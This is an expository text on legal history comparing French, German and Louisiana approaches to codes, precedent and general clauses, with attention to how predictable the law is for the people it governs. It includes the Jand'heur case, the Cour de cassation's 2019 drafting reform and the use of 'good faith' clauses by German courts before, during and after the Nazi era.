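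The French code lasted longer than the more detailed Prussian one, but its brevity may not be the reason. Rabel, writing almost a century and a half after the French code's enactment, found it still in force, though heavily modified. Prussia began repealing parts of its own code within a couple of decades, and the German Civil Code replaced most of the private law that remained in 1900. Hellwege ties the early repeals to the Prussian code's defense of a society of nobles, burghers and peasants that reformers were dismantling. A short code that preserved serfdom would presumably have become outdated too. The Prussian provisions on marine insurance, which followed European practice of the time, did not become outdated so quickly.

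The French code allows a comparison of detailed and general rules within one country. Article 151 required some adults to give their parents or grandparents formal notice before marrying. Rabel records that the legislature amended this requirement in 1896, 1907, 1919 and 1924 and abolished it in 1933. The general wording of Article 1382 did not change. This fits Portalis's warning about writing changeable details into a statute, although ideas about marriage were changing quickly and might have forced amendments to Article 151 however it was worded. The unchanged wording of Article 1382 is also weak evidence of stable law, because the courts came to hold car owners liable under Article 1384 instead.

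Two codes are too few to isolate the effect of detail, because Prussia and France also differed in their politics, their courts, the training of their lawyers and the range of subjects they codified. No one recorded how often lawyers in Berlin and Paris advised their clients correctly, which would be the most useful figure to compare.

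## How do past decisions count in courts that officially only apply a code?

Article 1384 of the French Civil Code did not make clear whether the keeper of a runaway cart had to pay for damage that care would not have prevented. In 1930 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, ruled that the keeper of a thing must pay for such damage. The judges presented this as the meaning of a phrase written in 1804 and mentioned no earlier decision, although French lawyers had been arguing about decisions on that phrase for more than thirty years.

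### A judgment in one sentence

The Court of Cassation accepts the facts as the lower court found them and decides only whether that court applied the law correctly. If it did not, the Court of Cassation quashes the decision and normally sends the case to a different court. *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation* (Floro, Dhorasoo et al., 2026) describes how the judges set out a ruling. The losing party's lawyer submits a list of grounds, each a separate legal complaint, and the court answers them one by one. When a ground succeeds, the answer usually opens with the *visa*, the words "Having regard to article ..." followed by the text the court relies on. Until 2019, the reasons began with *Attendu que* ("Whereas"), and the whole judgment was a single sentence.

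That sentence was a syllogism. The judges stated a principle, compared the court of appeal's holding with it, and concluded that the court of appeal had violated the article. *Renforcer la confiance dans le processus de décision* (2025), a report by a working group of Cour de cassation judges, explains this brevity. Judges feared that if they said too much, some of their statements would prove wrong in another context and make the law uncertain. They also feared that longer reasons would weaken the court's authority.

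An English ruling gives no official wording for its principle, so readers of the ginger beer case had to work out for themselves how far it went. The French statement of principle has fixed words that a lawyer can copy out like an article of the code. But the judges left out most of the facts and nearly all of their reasons, so it was hard to tell whether the principle covered a situation they had not considered. In *De la rédaction en style direct à la motivation enrichie*, Soulard, the court's first president, conceded that readers had sometimes misunderstood the scope of its decisions and that scholars had interpreted them differently.

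Specialists could get more out of the text because the judges used stock phrases. If a court of appeal had misapplied an article, the judges wrote that it had "violated the above-cited text", and if it had not established enough facts, they wrote that it had "deprived its decision of legal basis". Floro and colleagues wrote 149 text patterns to detect such phrases in recent rulings and sort successful grounds by the reason for quashing. Legally trained annotators agreed with the result for 181 of 200 grounds. This measures how easily someone can classify an existing ruling, not how well a lawyer could have forecast it.

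### How one phrase made owners liable without fault

For most of the nineteenth century, lawyers read the phrase in Article 1384 about things in one's keeping as only an introduction to the articles on animals and collapsing buildings. Anyone injured by some other object therefore had to prove that somebody was at fault.

A construction defect caused a tugboat's steam engine to explode, killing a mechanic named Teffaine. In June 1896 the Court of Cassation held the tugboat's owner liable under Article 1384, and ruled that the owner could not escape liability by proving that the builder was to blame or that the defect was hidden.

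Two years later the legislature set up a separate compensation scheme for workplace accidents, but courts could still apply the new reading of Article 1384 to other accidents. Over the next three decades they disagreed about whether keepers could escape liability by proving that they had taken care, and about whether the phrase covered things that somebody was operating, such as a moving car. In 1920 the Court of Cassation applied the phrase to a fire that had spread from barrels of resin. In 1922 the legislature responded by amending Article 1384 so that victims of a spreading fire had to prove fault, but it left the general phrase unchanged.

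In April 1925 a truck belonging to a store in Belfort knocked down and seriously injured a girl named Lise Jand'heur. A court of appeal required proof that the driver had been at fault. The Court of Cassation quashed that decision, but the second court of appeal, in Lyon, also required proof of fault. In February 1930 all the chambers of the Court of Cassation, sitting together, ruled that Article 1384 creates a presumption of liability against the keeper of a thing. To rebut it, the keeper must prove an outside cause for which they are not responsible, such as an unforeseeable and irresistible event. Proving that they did nothing wrong is not enough, and it makes no difference whether someone was driving the thing or whether it had a defect. Under the statute of 1837, the next court to hear the case had to accept this interpretation.

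The *Jand'heur* judgment followed the usual form. The judges cited Article 1384, stated the principle, reported what the Lyon court had held, and concluded that it had violated the text. They did not mention the tugboat case, the growth of motor traffic, or owners' ability to insure themselves.

The store could not have known the rule in April 1925, since two courts of appeal later got it wrong. After 1930, the rule was clear to anyone who knew the case, and it has changed little since. Parliament passed a special statute for traffic accidents in 1985, but the rule still covers most other objects.

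Further decisions settled who counts as the keeper. In one case, a thief stole a doctor's car and killed a postman with it. The combined chambers ruled in 1941 that the doctor was no longer the car's keeper, because he had lost the use, direction and control of it. French lawyers apply this test much as they would apply the article itself, although the article doesn't contain it.

### Did the judges hide what they were doing?

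The American legal historian John Dawson argued in *The Oracles of the Law* (1968) that French judges had acquired great power to make law while officially denying that they had any, and that their terse style spared them from justifying how they used it. In 1974 Adolphe Touffait, the chief public prosecutor at the Cour de cassation, and the law professor André Tunc published an article calling for more explicit reasons in judgments. According to the court's report, the article began the first debate on the subject within the court, and the debate did not resume for about forty years. The working group now says the traditional reasons were long conceived as "an illusion" meant to mask the judge's power.

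The American scholar Mitchel Lasser replied that critics such as Dawson had been reading the wrong documents. Before the court decides, one of its judges writes a report on the case, and an advocate general, an independent legal officer attached to the court, gives an opinion. Lasser found open argument in these papers about fairness, social needs and earlier decisions. Scholars then continued the argument in notes that law journals printed under the judgment. On this view, French lawyers spoke officially as if the code decided everything, but talked more candidly among themselves.

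*Jand'heur* supports Lasser, because a leading law journal printed the judgment together with the reporting judge's report, the chief prosecutor's opinion and a critical note by Professor Georges Ripert, so subscribers could read the arguments on both sides. Senior judges also sometimes discussed their methods openly. At the code's centenary in 1904, the court's first president, Alexis Ballot-Beaupré, said that a judge should ask what the drafters would have meant if they were writing the same article today, rather than search obstinately for what they had thought a hundred years earlier.

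So the judges did debate the law they were making, and interested lawyers often knew it, but this only partly solved the problem of advance notice. Journals printed the reports and opinions for selected cases, and mainly lawyers read them. Even they could not be sure which of the advocate general's arguments had persuaded the judges. For example, the court might have held a truck owner liable because owners can insure themselves, which might not apply to a child with a stick, or because trucks are dangerous, which might not apply to a parked bicycle.

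The supporting papers have become easier to obtain now that the court publishes some of them in its online database. A bill in the Assemblée nationale also provided for free electronic publication of the reporting judges' reports and the advocates general's opinions.

### The drafting reform of 2019

The court began to reconsider its style in 2014, under its first president Bertrand Louvel. In *Evoluer dans le mode de rédaction des arrêts*, Louvel (2022) writes that only initiates could understand the old style. Foreign judges had trouble understanding and translating the judgments, and in March 2019 the European Court of Human Rights remarked that a fuller explanation would have made the court's reasoning in one case easier to follow. From October 2019 the court required its judges to write in ordinary sentences, with numbered paragraphs and headings. In *Motivation des arrêts*, Matet (2022)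 recalls that the change that initially met the most resistance was dropping the single-sentence format, which the court had used for two centuries.

Much of the change was cosmetic. Hortala (2020), in *La réforme de la rédaction des décisions de la Cour de cassation*, compares the old and new versions of a passage from a railway accident case. The old version would have begun "Whereas the SNCF complains" (the SNCF is the state railway company), and the new one begins "The SNCF complains". The judges kept the *visa* and the syllogism. They were also slow to adopt the new form. Of the judgments Hortala counted, only 16 percent used it by early July 2020, although for July alone the figure was 352 out of 519.

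In some important cases, the judges began to give reasons they would once have left out. A January 2020 decision concerned Article 1382, on damage caused by fault. A fire at a power plant on the island of Réunion had stopped a sugar factory, and another sugar company had taken over part of its work. That company's insurer sued the plant's operator, with which the company had no contract. The judges had to decide whether the operator's breach of its contract with the factory was enough to make it liable to an outsider. In numbered paragraphs, they quoted the article, stated that a breach of contract can wrong a third party, and added that it was important not to hinder compensation. They concluded that the outsider need not prove any fault beyond that breach. Hortala complains that the remark about compensation stands awkwardly on its own. But the remark helps a lawyer judge how the court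 may treat the next outsider, and *Jand'heur* contained nothing like it.

The court calls the fullest version of the new style "enriched reasoning". Soulard says the judges used to state a principle and check the lower court's decision against it, but now they also justify the principle. They may quote parliamentary debates, discuss an interpretation they rejected, or cite the court's own earlier decisions. Citing precedents was delicate because Article 5 of the code forbids judges to lay down general rules. The working group believes Article 5 is no longer an obstacle, but insists that the court is not adopting common-law methods.

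Hortala is less sure. She thinks that if judges start citing particular paragraphs of earlier judgments, they will be marking out which reasons carry authority, much as common lawyers look for the *ratio decidendi*. That could make the case law harder to change, but it might equally help readers by showing them which words the court thought mattered.

Researchers led by Sébastien Pellé of the University of Toulouse Capitole have made the most detailed assessment of the reform. They searched the main fields of private and criminal law for judgments from October 2019 to the end of 2023 whose reasons went beyond the traditional form. According to the Cour de cassation report, which summarizes their results, they found 840 such judgments and classed 403 of them as enriched in the strict sense. References to earlier decisions were the most common new feature in every field they studied.

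These are small numbers for such a busy court. Matet puts its annual caseload at about 18,000 civil and 8,000 criminal appeals, so the 840 judgments come to fewer than one for every hundred appeals. At the other extreme, the judges reject many grounds without giving reasons. Floro and colleagues paired 121,536 grounds from 2016 to 2025 with the court's answers, and in roughly 32 percent of the pairs the ruling did not reproduce the complaint, mostly because the court had rejected it in this way. A lawyer preparing a similar appeal can learn very little from such a rejection.

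The Toulouse researchers also found it hard to tell from outside why some judgments received enriched reasons and others did not. Judgments of equal importance could have traditional, somewhat fuller or enriched reasons. The clearest pattern was that the court now almost always explained itself at length when it abandoned its own case law.

Since 1971 the Court of Cassation had applied a strict rule to cases it had quashed and sent back. If the new court of appeal followed its instructions, the losing party could not challenge the new ruling for doing so, even if the Court of Cassation had meanwhile changed its mind in another case. In April 2021 the judges cited their decisions of 1971 and 2006, explained the purpose of the rule, and relaxed it. They added that legal certainty gives nobody a right to unchanging case law, and that a change satisfies the need for predictability if the judges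 give fuller reasons for it.

A carefully reasoned judgment makes the law more predictable for people who read it before they act. It does not help someone who relied on the old case law and whose dispute reaches the court afterwards, since French judges, like English ones, normally apply their new interpretation to past events. In *Flanders v Goodfellow*, the New York court carefully explained why it was changing the rule, but it still applied the new rule to the dog owners.

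### Why one decision is not enough

The French doctrine of *jurisprudence constante* ought to make such surprises less frequent. Judges give weight to a consistent line of decisions, but no single decision binds them. Fon and Parisi, in *Judicial Precedents in Civil Law Systems*, trace the doctrine to the nineteenth century, when European lawyers stopped believing that a code could be complete. Courts that officially only applied the code began to follow settled lines of cases because this saved work and made their decisions more uniform. German lawyers have a similar concept, *ständige Rechtsprechung* ("permanent adjudication"), and treat a long line of decisions as a kind of judicial custom.

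Under *stare decisis* in England, a single Supreme Court ruling immediately binds every lower court. In France, a court of appeal may disagree even with a long line of decisions, as long as it bases its own judgment on the code, but it does so knowing that the Court of Cassation will probably quash that judgment.

English practice was once closer to the French doctrine. According to Pin's *The (In)evitability of Precedent* (2022), English judges for centuries looked for general trends in earlier cases, partly because they had only bystanders' rough notes of what other judges had said. A single precedent could become binding only once there were reliable law reports, which came in the nineteenth century. The House of Lords adopted the strictest version in 1898, when it laid down that it would not overrule itself, and it long kept to that rule. Pin argues that the rule partly defeated its own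 purpose, because judges who disliked an old precedent found artificial reasons to distinguish it, until nobody could say exactly what the precedent covered.

A court that is free to reject a line of decisions can do so openly, and is most likely to when a newer text contradicts them. In January 2026 the Court of Cassation's criminal chamber heard the case of a father whom a court of appeal had acquitted on the ground that parents have a "right of correction". French courts had long accepted this defense for mild physical punishment, although it appeared in no code. According to Les Petites Affiches (2026), a French law journal, the chamber quashed the acquittal and ruled that the right has no basis in French or international law. The father had little reason to complain of a lack of notice, because the Civil Code has required parents since 2019 to exercise their authority without physical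 or psychological violence.

### Louisiana's two systems of precedent

Louisiana took its private law from France and Spain and its court system from the rest of the United States. Algero studies the state for this reason in *The Sources of Law and the Value of Precedent*. Louisiana judges interpret a civil code, but they write long signed opinions, publish dissents and cite cases. The state still does not have *stare decisis*, so the form of judgments cannot be what makes precedents binding.

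Article 1 of the Louisiana Civil Code names only legislation and custom as sources of law, so court decisions officially do not count as law. The state supreme court applied this principle in *Doerr v. Mobil Oil* (2000). Residents had sued over pollution of their drinking water, and an insurer refused to pay because its policy excluded pollution. In January 1999 the same court had read such a clause broadly, in the insurers' favor. Less than two years later, it held in *Doerr* that this one decision did not bind it, because only a series of decisions with the same reasoning has considerable persuasive force. It then adopted a narrower reading. An insurer that had priced its policies by the 1999 ruling had relied on a decision the court did not regard as settled law.

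In 2002, in a case about the state's sodomy statute, the same court wrote that "the law is what this court has announced it to be". This sounds like *stare decisis* and is hard to reconcile with *Doerr*. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish between courts. A trial judge who ignores a recent ruling of the state supreme court can expect a reversal, so for that judge even one ruling is close to binding. No higher court reviews the supreme court's rulings on state law, so it can wait for a line of consistent decisions to form. Legal education may also have encouraged the view that court decisions are law. Barham, who served on the state supreme court, recalled that teachers relied so heavily on cases that students came to believe the law was whatever the courts said it was.

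Louisiana's code contains almost the same phrase about things in one's custody that the French judges interpreted in *Jand'heur*. In *Loescher v. Parr* (1975), a neighbor's magnolia, which looked healthy but was rotten inside, had fallen on a parked car. The state supreme court used the phrase to hold the tree's owner liable without proof of negligence. Unlike the French judges in 1930, it explained its choice in a full opinion and openly discussed French law. The rule lasted about twenty years, until the legislature in 1996 required victims to show that the owner knew or should have known of the defect. The French rule has lasted more than ninety years, though the judges who made it published hardly any reasons. One pair of cases proves little, and Louisiana's business groups had been lobbying to limit lawsuits, but explaining a decision openly evidently does not guarantee that the rule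 will last.

### When does a line of decisions become settled?

Lawyers who invoke *jurisprudence constante* rarely say how much agreement among past decisions it requires. In a mathematical model by Fon and Parisi, the legal system sets the share of decisions that must agree to settle a point, which is at least one half. Suppose the share is 75 percent, and courts have decided ten cases on whether a certain kind of claim is valid. If eight courts accepted the claim, the point is settled in plaintiffs' favor. If only two accepted it, the point is settled against them. If six accepted it, the agreement is only 60 percent, so the case law is what Fon and Parisi call "split", and later judges are free to decide the question afresh.

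The model follows two quantities over time. One is the share of all past decisions that accepted the claim, which the authors call L. The other is the share of recent decisions that did so, called p. They think of L as tradition and p as fashion. Two rules connect them:

- L moves towards p. If recent plaintiffs succeed less often than earlier ones did, the overall share falls, just as a poor mark lowers a student's average.
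- p depends on whether the law is settled. When L is at or above π, judges follow the tradition and p rises towards 100 percent. When L is at or below 1 − π, p falls towards zero. In between, p stays where it is.

A made-up example shows why the threshold matters. Plaintiffs have won 80 of the 100 cases decided so far. Judicial opinion then shifts, and plaintiffs win only 40 percent of the next year's 20 cases. Courts decide another 20 cases every year after that. As long as the law counts as settled, the influence of tradition raises the plaintiffs' success rate by ten percentage points a year.

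| Year | Success rate that year (75% threshold) | Share of all decisions (75% threshold) | Success rate that year (60% threshold) | Share of all decisions (60% threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 80% | – | 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 73% | 40% | 73% |
| 2 | 40% | 69% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 40% | 65% | 60% | 69% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 7 | 40% | 57% | 100% | 74% |

Fon and Parisi give the example of a terrorist attack that makes judges less willing to protect privacy. With the higher threshold, one year of this reluctance is enough to turn settled law into split law. Judges stop deferring to the tradition, and plaintiffs go on winning two cases in five. With the lower threshold, the tradition survives the shock, and every court eventually accepts the claim again. Fon and Parisi conclude that requiring more agreement among past cases leaves more questions unsettled. At a threshold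 of 75 percent, the law is split whenever plaintiffs have won between 25 and 75 percent of past cases. At 60 percent, the range is only 40 to 60. They suggest this may explain why some fields of civil law are so unstable even though civil lawyers prize certainty.

The model is theoretical, and Fon and Parisi did not test it on real decisions. It also assumes some of what it seems to show, namely that judges are drawn back to a settled line of decisions even if most recent ones went the other way. Fon and Parisi give every decision equal weight, though they suggest extending the model to courts of different rank. French lawyers do not weigh decisions equally. *Jand'heur* came from all the chambers sitting together, and it outweighed any number of contrary judgments from courts of appeal.

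A threshold protects people from a single eccentric judgment if the line of decisions is long. With a threshold of 75 percent, if 80 of 100 decisions agree, one more contrary decision lowers the share to just over 79 percent and the law stays settled. If 8 of 10 agree, one more contrary decision lowers it to 73 percent and the law is no longer settled. Under *stare decisis*, a lower court could not unsettle the law this way, though the highest court could overturn the whole line at once.

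The threshold at which a line of agreeing decisions begins to count mostly makes the law harder to know in advance. Nobody announces where it lies, so a lawyer who wants to know whether a line has passed it must find all the decisions and judge which are alike. When the case law is split, the lawyer can still estimate the odds, but the client has no rule to plan by. Waiting for agreement gives judges a chance to notice that the first decision was a mistake. The wait may be short in a busy field such as traffic accidents. But if a question reaches the courts once every five years, ten decisions take 45 years to accumulate, whereas a binding precedent gives notice after the first.

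## What happens when a code tells judges to enforce good faith?

French judges built liability without fault on a phrase that the drafters of 1804 had left unclear, whereas the drafters of the German Civil Code (BGB) gave judges discretion on purpose. Although the BGB is very exact, a few of its sections, called general clauses, tell judges to apply "good faith" or "good morals" without saying what these require. In 1923 Germany's highest civil court used one of these clauses to override the country's currency law, and ten years later judges began using them against Jews before the legislature had acted.

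### The dispute of 1814

Until 1871 Germany had no national legislature that could enact a code. Prussia had its code of 1794, parts of the Rhineland kept the French code, and many other areas used Roman law mixed with local custom.

In 1814, as the German states emerged from Napoleon's domination, the Heidelberg professor Anton Friedrich Justus Thibaut called for a single code. In the extract printed in the University of Passau's *Die Historische Rechtsschule*, he argued that private law, criminal law and procedure needed complete and rapid change. He wanted the German governments to enact the code together and protect it from the whim of any one of them. He thought this would take two to four years and cost less than half a regiment of soldiers.

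Friedrich Carl von Savigny, a professor in Berlin, replied the same year. He also wanted law to be certain and common to the whole nation, but he thought a code was the wrong way to achieve this. He believed that law grew like a language, first from a people's habits and later from the work of its jurists, and that the jurists of his day were not ready to write it down. Stern (1914) reprinted both pamphlets for their centenary in *Thibaut und Savigny*.

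Part of Savigny's argument was about predictability. Since no code can list every case, he wrote, it has to contain leading principles from which lawyers can derive the rest, as a geometer can work out a whole triangle from two sides and the angle between them. If the drafters have not mastered those principles, judges will appear to apply the code while actually deciding by something outside it. This fairly describes the Prussian judges who kept reading their code in the light of Roman law. But Savigny's alternative, better legal scholarship for all Germany, would not soon help a merchant whose goods crossed three legal systems on the way to market.

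Germany went without a national code for two generations, as Savigny wanted, partly because nobody had the power to enact the one Thibaut proposed. Meanwhile, Savigny's followers organized Roman law into a tight system of concepts. Work on a national code began in 1874, and its drafters relied heavily on that system.

### An exact code with a few open sections

The BGB's drafters wrote for trained lawyers. They put rules that apply across private law, such as those on making a contract, in a General Part at the front. The BGB defines a thing's accessories in two sections, where the Prussian code needed 68. A technical word keeps its meaning throughout, so *unverzüglich* ("promptly") always means "without culpable delay". Buying a newspaper involves three separate legal transactions: the agreement to sell, the transfer of the paper and the transfer of the coin. The buyer would not guess this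 from the sections on sale, but a lawyer who knows the system can work out what happens if one of the three is void.

According to Haferkamp, in *On the German History of Method in Civil Law in Five Systems*, this careful wording could have limited judges' freedom significantly. But the first drafting commission dropped a proposed set of rules on how to interpret the code, and the finished text contained these four provisions:

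| Section | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 138 | A transaction that offends good morals is void. |
| 157 | Judges must interpret contracts as good faith requires, with regard to customary practice. |
| 242 | A debtor must perform as good faith requires, with regard to customary practice. |
| 826 | Anyone who intentionally harms another in a way that offends good morals must pay for the damage. |

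Anstötz (2023), in *Die Anwendung der zivilrechtlichen Generalklauseln (§§ 242, 138 BGB) durch die Rechtsprechung*, explains that a general clause usually covers a very wide range of situations and refers the judge to values that the statute doesn't state. In their published reasons of 1888, the drafters conceded that the clause on good morals would give judges a latitude previously unknown in large areas of law and that mistakes were possible, but they trusted German judges to be conscientious.

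In 1901 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases, took good morals to mean the sense of decency of all people who think fairly and justly, which still left judges to decide who those people were.

### A mortgage repaid in paper

A US dollar cost 4.20 marks before the First World War and 4.2 trillion marks by late November 1923. German law made banknotes legal tender at face value, a principle lawyers summed up as "mark equals mark". Someone who had borrowed 13,000 marks in 1913 could therefore repay the loan with 13,000 paper marks, which at the November rate were worth less than a three-millionth of a US cent.

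The case that tested this principle, the Reichsgericht's *RGZ 107, 78* (1923), began before the worst of the inflation. Since 1913, a lender had held a mortgage of 13,000 marks on land at Lüderitzbucht in former German South-West Africa, now Namibia. When the debt fell due in April 1920, the landowner transferred 18,980 marks to cover the principal and overdue interest. The cost of living had already risen tenfold, so this sum would buy roughly what 1,900 marks had bought before. The lender refused to release the mortgage, the landowner sued, and two courts in Berlin ruled for the landowner.

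On 28 November 1923 the Reichsgericht reversed their decision. The judges reasoned that when the legislature made banknotes legal tender, it had assumed they would keep the value of hard money and had not foreseen a collapse. The currency provisions now conflicted with section 242, because they let debtors discharge their debts in a way that good faith forbade. Section 242 applied to all legal relationships, so it took precedence. The judges added that they could reach the same result under section 157 by asking what the parties would have agreed if they had foreseen the collapse.

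They also pointed out that the legislature itself had begun to make exceptions to "mark equals mark". That June, for instance, the Reichstag had passed a law on mortgages with a stable value.

The lender now had a possible claim to more money, but neither side could tell how much. The Reichsgericht refused to set a general scale. Courts were to consider mainly how far the land had risen in value, but also the debtor's economic strength, the kind of land, the taxes on it and any rent lost through tenant protection. The appeal court also had to decide whether the mark had fallen far enough by the spring of 1920 for any revaluation to be possible.

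The landowner objected that lawyers in 1920 had not recognized any such right. The court answered that "incorrect legal notions in the year 1920 can no longer be decisive today." A debtor who paid in 1923, three years after the landowner, had at least some warning. In May of that year, *Payment in Marks* (1923), in New Zealand's *Star* (Christchurch), reported that a court in Darmstadt had already allowed a lender to refuse paper marks.

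The lender's expectations count as well as the landowner's. Like everyone else who lent on a mortgage before the war, the lender had relied on getting back money worth about as much as the money lent. The currency law stayed the same, but its effect on these lenders changed completely. An unchanged text is of little use to someone whose contract depends on a fact the text presupposes, in this case that money keeps its value.

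The government planned to settle the matter by legislation. In early 1924 the association of Reichsgericht judges warned in a petition that no legislator could override a result that good faith demanded. Haferkamp reports that contemporaries thought this outrageous. The petition had no practical effect, because the court's combined civil senates and its president made clear they would not reject a validly enacted law on such grounds.

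An emergency decree of February 1924 gave holders of existing mortgages 15 percent of the original value and treated mortgages already repaid as closed. The Reichstag replaced this in July 1925 with a statute that raised the figure to 25 percent. A landowner with a prewar mortgage of 13,000 marks would have faced four different legal positions in less than two years:

| Date | What the landowner owed |
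|---|---|
| Before 28 November 1923 | 13,000 paper marks |
| After the Reichsgericht's decision | Whatever a court thought good faith required |
| February 1924 | 1,950 gold marks |
| July 1925 | 3,250 gold marks |

The fixed percentages were crude, since a struggling farmer had to pay at the same rate as a rich landlord, but anyone could calculate them. They were also less final than they looked, because the 1925 statute reopened many mortgages that borrowers had repaid since June 1922, including some that the decree had declared closed.

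### The flight into general clauses

The inflation had shown how much a court could do with section 242. The law professor Justus Wilhelm Hedemann wrote *Die Flucht in die Generalklauseln* ("The Flight into General Clauses") in 1932 and published it in 1933. He warned that judges who can always appeal to good faith may stop working through the specific sections, that parties can no longer predict the outcome, and that people in power can use the clauses to impose their will. Haferkamp quotes his description, written with the Soviet Union in mind, of a divided nation in which one half announces, "We are the guardians of public morality".

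National Socialist lawyers saw an opportunity in the general clauses Hedemann had warned about. Heinrich Lange called them "cuckoo's eggs" in a liberal legal system. Carl Schmitt wrote that once "good faith" referred to the interests of the people as a whole, the entire legal order would change without anyone amending a section. Hedemann himself later worked on the regime's planned People's Code.

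Anstötz describes how the courts put this into practice. In July 1933 a man named Günther adopted Manasse, a baptized Protestant and war veteran of Jewish descent who wanted a German-sounding name. That September a Berlin court held the adoption void under section 138, because concealing Manasse's descent conflicted with the new state's aim of separating the races. In 1935 a Hamburg court considered an agreement in which a non-Jewish owner had sold a coffee business, including its name, to a Jewish buyer. The seller had promised not to compete, and the buyer had obtained an injunction to enforce that promise. The judges admitted that no special provision forbade a Jewish owner to use such a name, but held the agreement void as an offense against good morals.

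The Reichsgericht also used section 242 to cut what people were owed. A widow was drawing a pension from her late husband's employer under a 1932 agreement, and the employer reduced it the following year. In April 1935 the court abandoned its own 1933 ruling and allowed such reductions, citing "purified" views of what good faith required. It added that the employer did not have to declare the reduction, because section 242 had already determined the true content of the debt. On that reasoning, the amount owed to the widow could have fallen below what her contract stated before anyone told her.

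The best-known study of these methods is Bernd Rüthers's *Die unbegrenzte Auslegung* ("Unlimited Interpretation"), which first appeared in 1968 and reached its ninth edition in 2022. In a later summary, *Methodenerfahrungen der Rechtswissenschaft im Nationalsozialismus*, Rüthers (1987) concludes that lawyers can use general clauses to justify a new ideology or distribution of power. The Nazi regime could not rewrite all of private law at once, so professors and judges gave the old statutes a new meaning.

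General clauses were only one of the tools Rüthers describes. Lawyers also treated Hitler's will, the party program and "healthy popular feeling" as sources of law. Nobody ranked these sources, and Rüthers writes that decisions were therefore no longer foreseeable. Officials also influenced the courts through guidelines, promotions and the removal of opponents.

Exact rules did not stop determined judges either. The BGB listed the obstacles to marriage, and Jewish descent was not among them. Yet in August 1935 a court in Königsberg refused to let a Jewish man and a non-Jewish woman marry, weeks before the Nuremberg Laws banned such marriages. It held that the code's provisions covered only marriages compatible with the "racial" order. So a code without general clauses would probably not have protected people from these judges. General clauses made it easier for judges to present a political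 decision as ordinary application of the code, and they spared the regime from having to legislate. Even so, lawmakers after 1933 created many new clauses on the public welfare, according to the legal historian Jaromír Tauchen.

### From "healthy popular feeling" to the constitution

After the war, some judges still held that good faith stood above legislation. In 1947 the British military government banned revaluation of debts and expressly forbade courts to use sections 157 or 242 to get around the ban. Haferkamp reports that a court president in Aschaffenburg replied in print that nobody could exclude good faith, because it was a requirement of morality.

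West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, provided another source of values. Erich Lüth, who ran Hamburg's press office, had called for a boycott of films by Veit Harlan, the director of the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süss*. Two companies involved in Harlan's new film sued Lüth. In 1951 a Hamburg court ruled that his call for a boycott offended good morals under section 826, and ordered him to stop or face a fine or imprisonment.

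Lüth complained that this violated his right to free expression, but constitutional rights chiefly protect citizens against the state, and his opponents were private companies. The Federal Constitutional Court held in *BVerfGE 7, 198* (1958) that these rights also form an "objective system of values" for the whole legal order. A civil court still applies the BGB to a private dispute, but it must start from those values when it decides what good morals require. The judges called the general clauses "points of entry" for constitutional rights and set aside the Hamburg decision.

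The image resembled one from 1933. Haferkamp notes that Günter Dürig, the constitutional lawyer whose theory influenced the court, called the clauses "breaching points", the term Lange had used when he wanted National Socialist ideas to flood the old law. Judges still used the clauses to bring outside values into the law, but those values now came from a published text that protected individual freedom, and a citizen could complain to a higher court if a judge ignored it.

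This made the law only somewhat more predictable. The constitution was a text that lawyers could read, unlike the feelings of all fair-minded people. But free expression can conflict with someone else's livelihood or reputation, and the Federal Constitutional Court said that the balance depended on all the circumstances. Lüth waited more than six years to learn how the court would strike that balance in his case.

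Courts could also use constitutional values to override a fairly clear rule. The University of Texas' *Tort Law* lists a 1973 case about an invented newspaper interview with Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran. The BGB allowed compensation for non-financial harm only where a statute provided for it, and no statute covered her case. The civil courts awarded her damages anyway, and the Constitutional Court approved.

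### How lawyers sorted the decisions into groups

Section 242 is one sentence long, and a commentary published in 1961 spent more than a thousand pages on it. German lawyers rely on such commentaries, which go through a code section by section and report the decisions under each. Under section 242, the writers sorted cases by what one party had done or what had gone wrong with the contract. Well-established groups include:

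- **Contradictory conduct.** A party may not go back on earlier behavior that the other side was entitled to rely on.
- **Dishonestly acquired rights.** A party may not enforce a right obtained through their own misconduct.
- **Forfeiture.** A party may lose a right by leaving it unused for too long in circumstances that suggest they have given it up.
- **Collapse of the basis of the contract.** A court may adjust or end a contract if circumstances that both sides took for granted change drastically, as the value of money did in 1923. The legislature wrote this doctrine into the BGB in 2002.

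Each group has its own tests. Suppose a tenant pays reduced rent because of a damp wall, and the landlord accepts the smaller sum for years without complaint, then sues for the difference. The tenant's lawyer would look under forfeiture and find that delay alone does not defeat the claim. The landlord's behavior must also have given the tenant good reason to think the matter was closed, and the tenant must have relied on that. A lawyer who knows these tests can give useful advice, but a tenant would learn almost nothing from reading section 242, which mentions only how a debtor must perform.

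Engisch, a legal theorist whom Anstötz discusses, contrasts general clauses with the older technique of describing particular groups of cases in the statute. The Prussian drafters had tried to describe such groups in advance. The commentators did it later, from decided cases, and had the advantage of knowing which disputes had arisen.

A similar development under section 138 shows how far such sorting can restore predictability. A 21-year-old woman with no vocational training had guaranteed 100,000 marks of her father's bank debts after a bank employee told her that the signature was just for the files. The Federal Court of Justice, West Germany's highest civil court, held her to the guarantee. In 1993 the Constitutional Court set that decision aside because the civil judges had not considered how unequal the two sides were. The civil courts then worked out a test for guarantees by close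 relatives. They normally presume that such a guarantee is void if the guarantor could not pay even the running interest on the debt from income and assets that creditors can seize. A bank can do that calculation before it lends, though the bank in the original case could not have known that it needed to.

The groups therefore help specialists predict how courts will treat familiar disputes, and help judges decide those disputes consistently. But they cannot set a final limit on what the good-faith clause covers, because a judge who meets a new kind of unfairness may start a new group and apply it to people who acted before the group existed.

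An unchanged doctrine can also conceal changes in the law. Haferkamp follows the doctrine that good faith is an inherent limit on every private right through successive editions of a standard commentary. In 1940 the commentator derived the limit from the values of the "national community". The 1951 edition kept the doctrine but based it on "general moral principles" instead, and by 1969 the last political language had gone. The doctrine was still in the commentary in 2012. A lawyer who compared only the doctrine in the 1940 and 1951 editions would have thought the law stable, although judges were now supposed to apply completely different values under it.

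## What became of codification in England and the United States?

England never enacted a general code of private law or of crime, although its lawyers drafted several. Parliament codified only some narrower fields, mostly commercial ones, while British officials gave India many of the codes that England lacked. In the United States, most states copied New York's procedure code of 1848, but only a few, all in the West, enacted the full civil code by the same author. Judges in California, one of those states, came to read the civil code as a summary of the case law it was meant to replace.

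### Criminal codes that Parliament did not pass

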